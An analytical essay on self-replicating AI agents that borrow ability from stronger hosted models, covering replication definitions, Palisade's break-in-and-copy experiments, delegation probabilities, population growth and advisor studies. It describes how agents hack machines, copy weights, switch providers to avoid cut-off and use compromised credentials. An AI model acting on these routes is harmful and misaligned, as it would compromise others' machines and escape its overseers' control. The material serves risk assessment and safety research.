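# Self-Replicating AI Agents That Call Stronger Models Through APIs

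## Replicating agents, hosted models and three ways to combine them

A replicating agent is an AI agent that sets up working copies of itself on other machines without human help. An ordinary computer worm also copies itself between machines, but it follows code written in advance. A replicating agent uses a language model to choose each action, so it can work around unfamiliar devices and unexpected error messages. OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation organisation METR all treat self-replication as a key capability in scenarios where people lose control of AI systems. Researchers have been testing models for it since at least 2023.

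Many of those tests measure whether a model can copy and run itself. An agent built on a weak model might manage this more easily by sending the tasks it fails at to a much stronger model that a company runs, and using the answers. If that works, the agent's own ability might hardly matter, and its success would depend mainly on whether the company gives it access and keeps serving it.

### Models, weights and harnesses

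A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its weights, a large file of numbers, store what it learned in training, and anyone who has that file and a powerful enough computer can run the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model in its glossary as one whose weights the public can download. "Open source" is a stricter label because it also covers components such as the training data, which most developers of open-weight models do not release.

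Publishing weights is a one-way step. A company can open a closed model whenever it likes, but it cannot recall a file that people have already downloaded, and it cannot watch what they do with it, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, explain. (Their guide is a joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases such models itself.)

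A hosted model runs on the servers of another organisation, called the provider. The customer's software sends requests and receives answers through an API (application programming interface), but does not receive the model's weights. The provider decides who gets an account, and it can read incoming requests and stop answering them. Some hosted models are also open-weight, because a company can host an open-weight model and sell access to it.

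A model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a harness (called scaffolding in older papers), which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and turns its output into actions. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, describes an agent as a language model embedded in a harness and argues that the ability worth measuring is that of the two together. In an old example Liu cites, putting GPT-3.5 in a loop that let it work on its answers over several rounds raised its score on a coding test from 48.1% to 95.1%, higher than the stronger GPT-4 scored in a single attempt.

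*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes agents built by METR's researchers that show how a harness works. The harness sends the model a prompt that states a goal and lists the available actions. The model writes out some reasoning and then an action. The harness carries out the action, for instance by running a command, controlling a web browser or passing a task to a second agent, then adds the result to the prompt and sends it back for the next step. This loop works the same way wherever the model runs. In the 2023 agents, the harness acted on a virtual machine under the researchers' control and called the models, GPT-4 and Claude, through OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs.

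### What counts as autonomous replication

The same paper set out a definition of autonomous replication and adaptation, often shortened to ARA. A system is capable of it to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

- earn an income, whether from freelance jobs or from crime online;
- turn that income, or anything else of value it holds, into extra computing power;
- set up its weights and harness on machines it has not used before, and make itself better;
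- notice that a plan is not working and switch to a different one.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left stealing the weights from the developer off the list. They wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk after a leak or a theft, when the agent already has the weights and whoever holds them can train the model further to bring out any ability to replicate. A test that required the model to break out of its developer's servers would miss this case. With an open-weight model, nobody needs to steal the weights.

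They wanted a threshold because risk becomes much harder to bound once a system can multiply outside human control. An evaluator then has to consider what thousands or millions of copies could do over years of running, including spending their earnings on more copies and possibly training better successors. Even crude harms such as ransomware become serious at that scale.

The researchers tried four agents on twelve tasks, all of which they thought easier than replicating in the wild, and the agents completed only the easiest ones. The agents used models from early 2023, so the result is little evidence about current ones, but two of the tasks are still instructive. One was to set up GPT-J, an open-weight model, on a rented server. An agent that can do this has much of what it needs to copy itself along with its weights. The other was to write a new language model agent that used OpenAI's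 API. If an agent can do that, it may not need to copy any weights to replicate.

The written definition covers this awkwardly, because an agent that does all its thinking through an API has no weights of its own to install. On a literal reading, such an agent can never be fully capable of ARA, although every agent in the 2023 study was of this kind. Later work has mostly followed the literal reading. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete working replica by copying model weights, application code and runtime environment to other machines. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University, 2025) requires a running copy that has the same functions as the original and is "separated" from it, meaning that the copy keeps going if the original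 stops.

Pan and colleagues chose mainly models with downloadable weights for their experiments because a copy of an agent whose model is available only through a remote API still depends on a server that hasn't been copied. If OpenAI shut down the server behind its o1 model, the agent and its replica would both stop working. This is a good reason to exclude such agents from an experiment on self-sufficiency, but a weaker reason to ignore them as a threat. An ordinary computer virus also depends on its host, and it does plenty of damage before anyone cleans the machine.

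### Copying the weights

The three designs differ in where the model runs. A weight-based replicator copies its own model to the new machine. Pan and colleagues divided this process into four milestones: getting access to the target machine, transferring the code and the weights, installing the model and starting it as a running service, and starting the harness so that the new agent can accept requests. They gave each of 32 systems ten trials in a contained test environment and found that 11 could complete the whole sequence, including one whose model had only 14 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) and could run on a personal computer. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that open-weight models have since done the same on machines they had first broken into.

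The weights make this design large and slow to copy. A model with 500 billion parameters, at the common precision of two bytes each, takes up about one terabyte. Uploading it over a slow home connection at 10 megabits a second would take more than nine days. A 14-billion-parameter model at the same precision takes up 28 gigabytes and would take about six hours.

Transfer time can be a misleading measure of how hard replication is, though. If the model is open-weight, the agent doesn't need to upload it, because the new machine can download it from a public site. The agent still has to find a machine with enough memory and processing power to run the model, and the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware. If the model is closed, the agent has to get the weights out of the company that guards them, which is much harder than completing a slow upload.

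### Copying only the text files

An API-only replicator copies its own files but not the model it calls. *Personality Self-Replicators* (eggsyntax, 2026) gives the fullest description, drawing on OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness for running personal agents. A few text files holding an agent's character, instructions and notes distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. They total roughly 50 kilobytes, which is a twenty-millionth the size of a terabyte of weights. Even if an agent has accumulated a megabyte of history and to-do lists, the upload takes about a second on the same slow connection.

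The 50 kilobytes do not include the harness, OpenClaw, which has some 8,000 files. The agent does not need to carry it, because anyone can download it from its public repository or from one of about 51,000 copies. The agent is small partly because other people publicly host most of its software and a provider hosts the model.

eggsyntax gives a harmless example. Alice sets up an OpenClaw agent, names it BobClaw and tells it to make a copy of itself on DigitalOcean, a company that rents out servers. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her login to rent a small virtual server. It downloads OpenClaw there, copies its own text files across and starts the new agent. In the morning there are two BobClaws with the same personality and the same aims. No weights have moved, and both agents get their thinking from a hosted model.

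Alice asked for the copy, the servers are in her name, and she can delete either agent when she wants. The worrying cases are those where Alice no longer oversees the agent, either because she has stopped paying attention or because it runs somewhere she does not control. The agent then has to keep a server running and maintain access to a model without her, which eventually costs money. The post's author considers copying well within the reach of current models and spends more time on how the agent would pay for its servers and model calls.

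The term "personality self-replication" refers only to this pattern, in which an agent copies its defining files to another place, gets the copy running, and may then spread further. The agent can easily change itself by adding a line to one of its files, and the versions that spread best will become the most common. eggsyntax considers this much less dangerous than a capable model escaping with its weights, and closer in danger to computer viruses, but expects it to happen sooner because it takes less skill. In early 2026, there was little evidence on how well OpenClaw agents perform over long tasks. One reader who ran such an agent for research replied that it was mostly passive and kept stopping to ask for permission, which would hinder replication.

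In a note dated 25 March 2026, the author credited the UK AI Security Institute with describing the case first, in RepliBench, a set of replication tests that the institute published in April 2025. RepliBench deals mainly with agents that copy weights, but it includes a variant labelled "API only". A former institute staff member wrote in the comments that the institute had analysed the variant a good deal internally, but that they had failed to persuade colleagues to publish much of the analysis.

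### Running a small model and calling a large one

A mixed replicator carries a small open-weight model, runs it on whatever machine it has reached, and sends the subtasks that the small model cannot manage to a stronger hosted one. eggsyntax does not treat this as a separate design but expects replicators to move toward it. The earliest would call the leading commercial models, and more would run a model of their own as open models improve.

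The three designs compare as follows.

| Design | What it copies | What it needs every day | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-based replicator | Weights, the software that runs them, and the harness | A machine strong enough to run the model | Whoever controls each machine |
| API-only replicator | A few text files and the harness, which it can download afresh | A small server and working access to a hosted model | The server's owner, or the provider |
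| Mixed replicator | A small model's weights, the software that runs them, and the harness | A machine that can run the small model, and a hosted model when a hard subtask comes up | Whoever controls each machine; the provider can only withdraw its help |

For a weight-based replicator, the last column is the alarming one. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at small models running on cheap household devices such as TV boxes. They pointed out that a population of these would have no central point to shut off, so somebody would have to clean the devices one at a time. Tse and colleagues left loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they saw no substantial evidence that it does. They promise to add it if such evidence turns up, and a replicator that no provider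 can cut off would seem to be a candidate for that evidence.

An API-only replicator does have a central point of control, because the model's provider can cut it off, but this is less final than the o1 example suggests. That example assumes the agent is tied to one model. A harness like OpenClaw can work with models from many providers, so an agent that loses one may be able to switch to another that is good enough and doesn't refuse the work. In March 2026 eggsyntax thought that only the most sophisticated models could keep a long-running agent going, which left a few companies to decide whether such agents could run. As more models become good enough, a refusal by any one company matters less.

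The effect of a cut-off on a mixed replicator depends on which subtasks it was sending to the provider. Suppose the small model can keep an existing copy running but needs help each time it sets up a new one. Losing the provider would stop the population from growing, but existing copies would keep running. If the agent needs help every day just to keep its server, it is hardly better off than an API-only replicator, and it has a larger file to copy.

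The agent also has to delegate properly. It must give the other model enough context and get back a result it can use, which can fail even when the other model is competent. In the 2023 METR study, Kinniment and colleagues gave an agent a simulated phishing task aimed at a consenting Harvard student. The agent delegated the background research to a second agent, but its instructions left out that the student was at Harvard. The second agent returned research on a different person with the same name, and the first agent based its email on it. Both agents used GPT-4, and a stronger model might have done no better research with the same instructions.

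How much this matters depends on what small models are bad at. Zhou and Freeman found that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could already complete many of the individual steps of replication, but made mistakes when they had to put the steps together from start to finish. GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model, completed the whole chain in their simplified tests, as did stronger models, and the two researchers expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026. A mixed replicator might avoid that wait by paying for access to a stronger model, but putting the steps together is not obviously a subtask it can hand off. The ability of the model doing the replicating may therefore still matter, even if the agent can pass other hard subtasks to a stronger model.

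## The argument that a call can replace the agent's own ability

On the opposite view, the agent's own ability stops mattering once it can call a stronger model. Spelled out, that argument has six premises:

1. Replication is a chain of subtasks, and the chain breaks if any one of them fails.
2. An agent built on a weak model fails at some of these subtasks.
3. A stronger hosted model succeeds at them.
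4. The agent can hand these subtasks over and use what comes back.
5. The agent can get access to the hosted model and keep it.
6. The provider does not stop the agent.

The conclusion is that the agent's own ability no longer decides whether it replicates.

Part of the appeal is that an agent can call a model that is too large to copy. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could not feasibly copy itself because it needs too much computing power.

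The conclusion can mean that the agent's ability makes no difference, or only that it makes less difference than access does, so that testing the agent's own model misses the main barrier. The second claim is much easier to defend, because the first requires the handover to work equally well for a weak agent and a capable one, which the fourth premise assumes.

### Whether replication divides into subtasks

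The UK AI Security Institute designed RepliBench to test models separately on the component tasks of replication. It reasons that a model that can't do all of them probably can't replicate, but it does not treat success on every task as proof that a model can. In the 2025 results, the best models did well at tasks such as navigating the websites of companies that rent out computing power, but struggled to set up copies on new machines. An agent with these strengths and weaknesses would need help with only some of the tasks.

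However, AISI cautions that a model might succeed at every task and still fail to replicate. This is a problem for the argument, because replication would then also require something that isn't one of the tasks, such as keeping track of what has been done and carrying the right details forward. It is hard to see how an agent could delegate that as a subtask. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compares RepliBench with the Fudan experiments of Pan and colleagues and concludes that the gap between doing the component tasks and replicating under realistic constraints "remains substantial". Both studies date from 2025, so this is weak evidence about current models.

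The newer tests by Zhou and Freeman show the same pattern. A 9-billion-parameter model, one of the small models that struggled to join the steps together, could still get a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware, which is a fiddly job for a person. GLM-5.2, which did complete the chain, reached all eight machines in the test network in four of five trials, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). The machines had an open port that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound on real-world success.

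GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout because the emulated devices were too small for it. Critics objected that this was not self-replication. The separate server makes the test more useful for the argument about calls, because a strong model directed the copying onto devices that could not have run it. But GLM-5.2 directed the process from the start, so we can't tell from the test whether a weak model could have directed it and called GLM-5.2 when it got stuck.

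### What one call adds

Suppose the agent has reached a step that it can complete by itself with probability p. If it sends the step to a hosted model instead, four things have to go right:

- A is the probability that access works, meaning that the agent has a valid account or key with credit on it;
- S is the probability that the provider lets the request through;
- H is the probability that the handover works, so that the stronger model gets what it needs and the agent can use the result;
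- q is the probability that the stronger model succeeds at the task.

Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so the call succeeds with probability A × S × H × q. If all four are 0.9, the product is about 0.66. The agent should then make the call if it completes the step only a third of the time by itself, but not if it completes it three-quarters of the time. The argument is right that the worse the agent is at a step, the less reliable the call has to be to help.

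However, only q measures the stronger model's ability. Even if a new release raises q to 1, a call still fails whenever access, the provider or the handover fails. With H at 0.5, at least half of calls fail, whichever model answers. H also depends partly on the weak agent, which must decide what to ask and include. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) describes a test by Zhou and Freeman in which a 9-billion-parameter model could ask Claude Opus 4.8 for help. This made no difference because the small model didn't know what to ask.

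Call outcomes are also not independent. If an agent makes ten calls and access fails at random a tenth of the time, all ten get through only 35% of the time. But the ten calls would probably use the same account, so usually all of them would get through, and once the provider closed the account, every later call would fail. Refusals probably cluster by task as well, since a provider has more reason to refuse help with a break-in than with installing ordinary software.

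An API-only replicator is an extreme case. It has hardly any handover to get wrong, but without API access its p is zero at every step.

A mixed replicator has a second chance. If it notices that a call has failed, it can try the step itself. Let c stand for A × S × H × q, and let n be the probability that the agent notices a failed call. It then completes the step with probability

c + (1 − c) × n × p.

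If the agent notices every failure, making the call first never lowers its chances, although it takes time and money. If it notices none, the call is worth making only when c is greater than p. Between these extremes, calling can help even when c is less than p. For example, an agent that has a 30% chance of completing the step alone and notices half of its failed calls gains from calling if the calls succeed more than about 18% of the time.

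An agent can easily notice a closed account or a refusal, because it normally gets a message saying so. If it hands over a task badly, however, it can get a fluent answer to the wrong question. METR's 2023 agent, for example, received research on the wrong person and used it to write its phishing email. To catch such mistakes, the agent needs a check that it can run and understand. When it installs a model, it can check whether the new copy answers a request. A plan for earning money has no such check, and the agent may not find out for weeks that the plan was bad.

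The formula slightly overstates the agent's chance of success. It assumes that a failed call changes nothing, but a clumsy attempt could break the new machine or alert its owner. It also uses the same p for the second try, although the steps a strong model fails are likely to be the ones where a weak model does worst. This second problem matters less when the call failed because the account was closed, since that is unrelated to the step's difficulty.

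### Palisade's test of the gap

The best available measure of what a stronger model could add comes from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which the security research lab Palisade Research published in May 2026. The researchers instructed agents to take control of another machine and set up a working copy of a model there, with no human help after the opening prompt. Each run used two containers, which are isolated environments that behave much like separate computers. One held the agent and the files it had to copy. The other ran a website that the researchers had built with a single security weakness, without telling the agent what it was.

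They tracked eight milestones. Four covered the break-in: finding the website, obtaining login details, logging in to the machine, and confirming full administrator control. The other four covered the copying: finding the model's files, getting the weights onto the target, starting the model there, and getting an answer from it. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

Four open-weight models from the Qwen family copied their own weights. The hosted models, three generations each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5, have no access to their own weights, so they installed those of Qwen3.5-122B (about 119 gigabytes) instead. A successful run by Claude therefore produced a working copy of Qwen rather than a second Claude.

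The table gives the results against the first target. It leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Runs | Full control of the target | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 16% |
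| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 96% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 85 | 91% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 94% | 33% |

Every hosted model broke in more than 90% of the time, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which never produced a working copy. Almost all the progress between generations was in copying, where Claude Opus went from 6% to 81% in nine months. Over the same period, open-weight models caught up with some hosted ones, and Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4 while running on a single data-centre GPU. Which hosted models count as "stronger" therefore changes quickly. Newer hosted and open-weight models have appeared since the test, so these percentages are already somewhat dated.

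The researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies. Copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs at the second link of the chain and 6% at the third, against targets with different weaknesses. In a separate demonstration without containers, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. It spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers ended the experiment.

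The test conditions were easy. Each website had one simple weakness and none of the usual defences, such as a web firewall or intrusion detection. The websites also stored login details for the underlying machine, which real ones rarely do. The prompt named a target whose GPUs could run the model. The researchers did not test whether agents could find such reachable, vulnerable machines on the open internet, which they think is probably the main bottleneck for replication in practice. The agents also did not have to earn money or keep a copy running for weeks. Opus 4.6's 81% therefore applies only to the middle of the chain, and its chance of completing the whole chain in the wild would be lower.

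The comparison between Qwen and the hosted models is also uneven because their setups differed. Each hosted model ran as a single agent that did both the break-in and the copying, while each Qwen model ran as one agent that broke in and then launched a helper to do the copying with a fresh context window (the amount of text a model can work with at once). The researchers split the work so that Qwen would not run out of context, but this added a handover that the hosted models didn't need. The harnesses differed too. When a helper started and then failed, the cause was usually a full context window or a file transfer that timed out, and the researchers don't regard either as a limit on the model's ability.

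Some of the gap between 19% and 81% therefore reflects the setup, and a better harness might close part of it. The small number of runs is less of a worry, because the 95% confidence intervals implied by the run counts don't overlap. They are about 10–33% for Qwen3.5-122B and 65–90% for Opus 4.6.

### A worked example

Palisade did not test a weak agent that calls a strong model, but its milestones allow a rough estimate by multiplying one model's break-in rate by another's copying rate. The figures in this table are illustrative and calculated from the test results. No one has measured the combinations.

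| Who does what | Break-in | Copying after a break-in | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B does everything | 30 of 47 (64%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 19% |
| Qwen sends the break-in to Opus 4.6 | 35 of 36 (97%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 29% |
| Qwen sends the copying to Opus 4.6 | 30 of 47 (64%) | 29 of 35 (83%) | 53% |
| Qwen sends the copying, but half of the handovers fail | 30 of 47 (64%) | 41% | 26% |
| Opus 4.6 does everything | 35 of 36 (97%) | 29 of 35 (83%) | 81% |

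If every call goes through and every handover works, having Opus do the copying nearly triples Qwen's success rate. Having Opus do the break-in helps much less, because Qwen is already fairly good at it. The estimate assumes that Opus would do as well on machines that Qwen had broken into as it did on machines that it had broken into itself. That may be optimistic, since Opus would know only what Qwen passed on.

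The 50% handover rate comes from the same experiment. After Qwen3.5-122B had full control of the target, its helper started in only 15 of 30 cases, even though the prompt included an instruction not to stop until the helper was running. Calling another company's model might be easier or harder than launching a helper, but at a 50% rate, most of the gain from using Opus disappears. If access also works 90% of the time and the provider allows 90% of requests, success falls to 21%, barely above Qwen's rate alone.

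These results suggest that Qwen would do better with a reliable handover to a second Qwen than with an unreliable one to Opus. Of the 15 helpers that started, 9 produced a working copy. If a helper had started every time and done equally well, Qwen would have succeeded in about 38% of runs without any outside model.

Other combinations support the argument better. Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy, but it broke in 36% of the time. If it could hand the copying to Opus without error, it would succeed in about 30% of runs. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 each scored 33% alone, but the Qwen model was worse at breaking in and GPT-5.4 was worse at copying. If GPT-5.4 did the break-in without refusing and Qwen3.6-27B did the copying, the pair would reach about 54%. So the hosted model only has to be stronger than the agent at the step where the agent fails.

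For the same reason, calling a famous model can make an agent less successful. If Qwen3.5-122B had sent the copying to Opus 4.5, success would have fallen from 19% to about 10%, and with GPT-5.1 it would have fallen to zero, even though both hosted models were better than Qwen at breaking in. An agent that chose its helper by general reputation would have done worse than it did alone. To choose well, it would have needed to know its own weaknesses.

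### From one copy to many

A higher success rate matters to this argument only if it changes whether agents can keep multiplying. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) treats adding an agent as a task with many steps and lists using compromised API credentials as one way to do it. In its model, when agents work independently, the population grows only if the success rate multiplied by the number of agents each success adds is greater than the share of agents lost over the same period.

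If each success adds one copy and a quarter of all copies disappear in each round, a population that succeeds 19% of the time dies out, while one that succeeds 53% of the time grows quickly. At 26%, the success rate when half of the handovers fail, the population barely grows. A small increase in the success rate can therefore matter a great deal to an agent that is already close to 25%, but very little to one that is far below it.

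For the added ability to last, each new copy must also be able to make calls. Palisade used its measured success rates and copying times to build a public simulator of repeated copying, which assumes an unlimited supply of targets. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the simulator gives 13,000 copies in twelve hours for Opus, which the researchers present as an upper limit. The number is about the same if every agent, old or new, tries to copy itself every 45 minutes and succeeds 81% of the time.

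But in the test, Opus made copies of Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeds 19% of the time. If only the original agent could use Opus and its copies had to work without it, the same sixteen rounds would produce about 65 copies. Almost every copy would also need working access to Opus for the total to come close to 13,000.

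## What the weak agent must still do itself

The argument about API calls assumes that a weak agent can hand a hard step to a stronger model and use the answer. To do that, the agent must itself notice that the step is beyond it, describe the step, choose what information to send, judge the answer, carry it out, and fit the result into work that may go on for days.

An ordinary repair job shows how each of these can go wrong. Suppose an agent running a small model looks after a choir's website. The web server, the program that sends out the pages, won't start because its log file has filled the disk. A strong hosted model would find the cause within minutes if it were running the commands, but the small model is running them, and the hosted model receives only what the agent sends.

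### Three ways to divide the work

The small model can carry out the task itself and call a larger model for advice. Anthropic sells this arrangement as a feature of its API and describes it in *The advisor strategy* (2026). The small model runs the commands and reads the results. When it reaches a decision it can't make, it calls the larger model, which returns a plan or a correction and never uses the tools itself.

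Alternatively, the small model can assign whole tasks to other models. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model at NVIDIA to do this. It can search the web, run code or call several larger models, including GPT-5, and decides what to do with each result. In the choir's case, the small model would hand over the entire job of getting the site back.

A large model can also direct the work and delegate routine tasks to small ones. In *Minions* (2025), a Stanford project, a hosted model delegates work to a small model on the user's own device, which cuts the cost of the hosted model by a factor of 5 to 26. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5, directing several copies of the cheaper Sonnet 5, reached 96% of its own score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, at 46%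 of the cost. For the choir, the hosted model would decide what to check and the small model might read through the log.

The small model has the least to do when the large model is in charge, but the agent then can't make any decisions once it loses access to the large model. The claim that a weak agent can borrow ability mainly concerns the other two arrangements, where the small model is in charge.

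### How much ability a pair recovers

The best measurements of such pairs come from ordinary work such as fixing software. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) paired Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which did the work, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave advice up to four times per task. *R2V Agent* (Hemadri, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) used four small open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and let a larger model take over single steps. Su and colleagues tested their small model before and after training it to delegate.

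| Experiment | Tasks | Small model alone | Large model alone | Pair | Work sent to the large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sowietzki and colleagues | Fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 18% | 62% | 48% | 2.8 requests for advice per task |
| Sowietzki and colleagues | Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 21% | 51% | 35% | 2.5 requests per task |
| Sowietzki and colleagues | Simulated customer service (τ²-bench) | 73% | 98% | 93% | At most 4 requests per task |
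| Hemadri and colleagues | Short programming problems (HumanEval+) | 92% | 99% | 94% | 0.6% of steps |
| Hemadri and colleagues | Household tasks in a text game (TextWorld) | 65% | 99% | 98% | 42% of steps |
| Hemadri and colleagues | Command-line work (TerminalBench) | 81% | 98% | 93% | 34% of steps |
| Su and colleagues, before training | Expert exam questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 5% | 35% | 31% | 6.0 calls to GPT-5 per task |
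| Su and colleagues, after training | Expert exam questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 5% (untrained) | 35% | 37% | 1.6 calls to GPT-5 per task |

(The call counts for Su and colleagues are averages over this test and two others. The small model could also call other models, and "alone" in their rows means with web search and code tools but no other models.)

Pairing closed about two-thirds of the gap between the small model and the large one in the software test, and 44% of it in the first command-line test. The two sets of command-line results aren't comparable, because Hemadri and colleagues first trained their small models on recordings of larger models doing this kind of task.

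An untrained model that could answer 5% of the exam questions reached 31% once it could call other models. This looks like the strongest evidence for the argument, but the small model could forward each exam question as written, while the choir's agent has to write the question itself.

The agent's performance also depends heavily on which models it can call. When Su and colleagues swapped the helpers for a set that included Claude Opus 4.1 but not GPT-5, the untrained model's exam score fell from 31% to 13%, and the trained model's fell from 37% to 22%. Opus 4.1 scored 20% when it worked alone with the basic tools.

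A good adviser doesn't always make up for a weak model. Working alone, Anthropic's small Haiku model scored 19.7% on BrowseComp. With Opus advising it, Haiku scored 41.2%, still 29% below the score of Sonnet, a mid-sized model, without an adviser. Sonnet gained only 2.7 percentage points from the same adviser on a coding test. A small model that is already good also needs less help. On another coding test, Sonnet 5 reached about 92% of Fable 5's score while calling Fable roughly once per task, according to The Decoder.

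### Noticing that a step is too hard

The choir's agent might run the command that starts the web server, see no error message and report that the site is back, even though the program stopped a second later. The agent never asks for help, so the hosted model's ability makes no difference.

Small models often fail because they check their work poorly. When Gemini 3 Flash worked alone on the software tasks, Sowietzki and colleagues traced 86% of its failures mainly to poor checking. They then gave the agent access to the stronger model and let the language model that coordinates the agent decide when to call it. It made an average of 0.41 calls per task, and 77% of them came in the last third of the run. The success rate rose only from 18% to 29%.

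The 48% in the table came from giving this decision to a separate controller instead of the language model. The controller used simple signs: how far the task had progressed, whether the latest output contained an error, and whether the agent had already received advice. It learned when to ask for advice from 50 practice tasks with known outcomes. The timing it learned varied with the kind of work. On software tasks, more than half of its requests came just before the agent submitted its work, while in customer service 82% came in the middle of the conversation. A controller for replication would presumably need its own practice tasks.

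A small model's uncertainty about its next words is also an unreliable warning of failure. In the household game, Hemadri and colleagues tried a rule that called the larger model when this uncertainty was high. The rule made almost no calls and success stayed at 65%, so the small models were failing about a third of their tasks without unusually high uncertainty. A separate small network that also received scores from automatic checks on each proposed action produced better results.

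Anthropic's documentation for its advice feature, *Advisor tool*, describes a simpler remedy, in which the developer adds a reminder if Haiku 4.5 has not asked for advice by its second turn. In the company's tests, this raised Haiku's success rate by about 7 percentage points. But on tasks where the first request normally came at the seventh turn or later, a reminder at the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points, since the adviser had little information to work with.

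An agent can do without this ability almost entirely. Sowietzki and colleagues also tried a fixed rule, with no learning, under which the agent asked for help before committing to an approach, when it got stuck and before it finished. This reached 41% on the software tasks. Asking at every decision point, with up to ten requests allowed, reached 55%, which beat the learned controller but took nearly twice as many requests. Whoever writes the harness can therefore make up for much of a small model's poor self-knowledge, as long as the agent can afford the calls.

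Older methods did worse here because they choose a model at the wrong time. An agent often discovers the hard part of a task only after it has started work. RouteLLM picks a model before the task starts, and FrugalGPT starts with a cheap model and switches to a more expensive one if the answer scores badly. They reached 30% and 31% on the same software tasks.

### Describing the step and choosing what to send

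Suppose the choir's agent does notice that the site is down. It might ask the hosted model how to install a web server. The instructions are correct, but the new installation also fails because the disk is full. Or the agent might ask the right question but send only the last line of the log, an error showing that the program cannot write to a file. The hosted model then suggests changing the file's permissions, which is a sensible guess because nothing it received mentioned the disk.

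*SwarmBench* (2026) tests how well models direct other models. Its grading guide lists failures of this kind, such as making a vague request like "check this" or choosing a helper without considering what the subtask needs.

Anthropic's feature avoids the first problem by having the small model send an empty request instead of writing a question. Anthropic's server then forwards the whole record of the work so far, including every command and result, to the stronger model. The feature only works when both models are Claude models on Anthropic's servers, so a mixed replicator running its own open-weight model could not use it. But the replicator's harness could forward the record to a hosted model in the same way. Forwarding the record would probably have prevented the mistake in METR's phishing test, where the agent's instructions omitted a fact it already had.

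Forwarding the agent's full record doesn't help with facts the agent never looked up. If it hasn't checked the disk, the record contains nothing about the disk, and an adviser without tools can't check it either. The adviser can tell the agent which command to run and wait for another request. Several rounds of this may well solve the problem, but each round requires another call. If the record is too long for the adviser to read, the call fails. Forwarding everything also gives the provider a full account of what the agent has been doing.

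How well small models gather information seems to depend more on their age than on their size. *Toward Agentic SysAdmin* (2026) compared how models answered system administration questions when given the information up front and when working in a loop with tools. Ministral 3, with 14 billion parameters, improved from 43% to 88% with the tools. Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, fell from 34% to 11%, but the newer Qwen 3.5, with 9 billion parameters, rose from 72% to 83%. A developer building an agent today would have little reason to choose Llama 3.1, so its result is less relevant to current agents than to older ones.

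### Judging and carrying out the answer

Even if the hosted model correctly identifies the full disk and recommends deleting the old log files, the agent might reject this advice because its own test shows the home page loading, but that test is reading a saved copy. Or it might accept the advice but delete the whole log folder, after which the web server fails to start because the folder is missing.

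Once requests were well timed, ignored advice became the main problem in the software test. It was the primary cause of 58% of the best pair's remaining failures, and that share rose to 71% with up to ten requests per task. People checked a sample and confirmed that the small model had received relevant advice and had not acted on it. In customer service, the rate of ignored advice stayed below 7%.

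These percentages amount to about 45 of the 150 software runs. Following the advice would probably not have rescued all of them, because rescuing all 45 would have raised the pair's score to 78%, well above the 62% the stronger model scored alone. Some of the advice must have been incomplete, wrong, or too hard for the small model to use.

Having the small model follow all advice blindly is therefore a poor fix. Anthropic suggests instructing it to take advice seriously but to adapt if a step fails in practice or a source contradicts a specific claim. Anthropic also recommends warning it that a passing test may not cover the problem the adviser raised. If the evidence and the advice conflict, the small model should ask again and explain the conflict. This guidance is reasonable, but the small model needs some understanding of the problem to follow it.

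A stronger model's plans can be harder for a weak agent to follow. In *DCAS* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model scored 57.8% with plans by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and between 54.2% and 56.0% with plans by the more capable Opus 4.5. Opus may have left out steps that the small model couldn't work out. But the difference is small, and the harness may also have suited Sonnet better.

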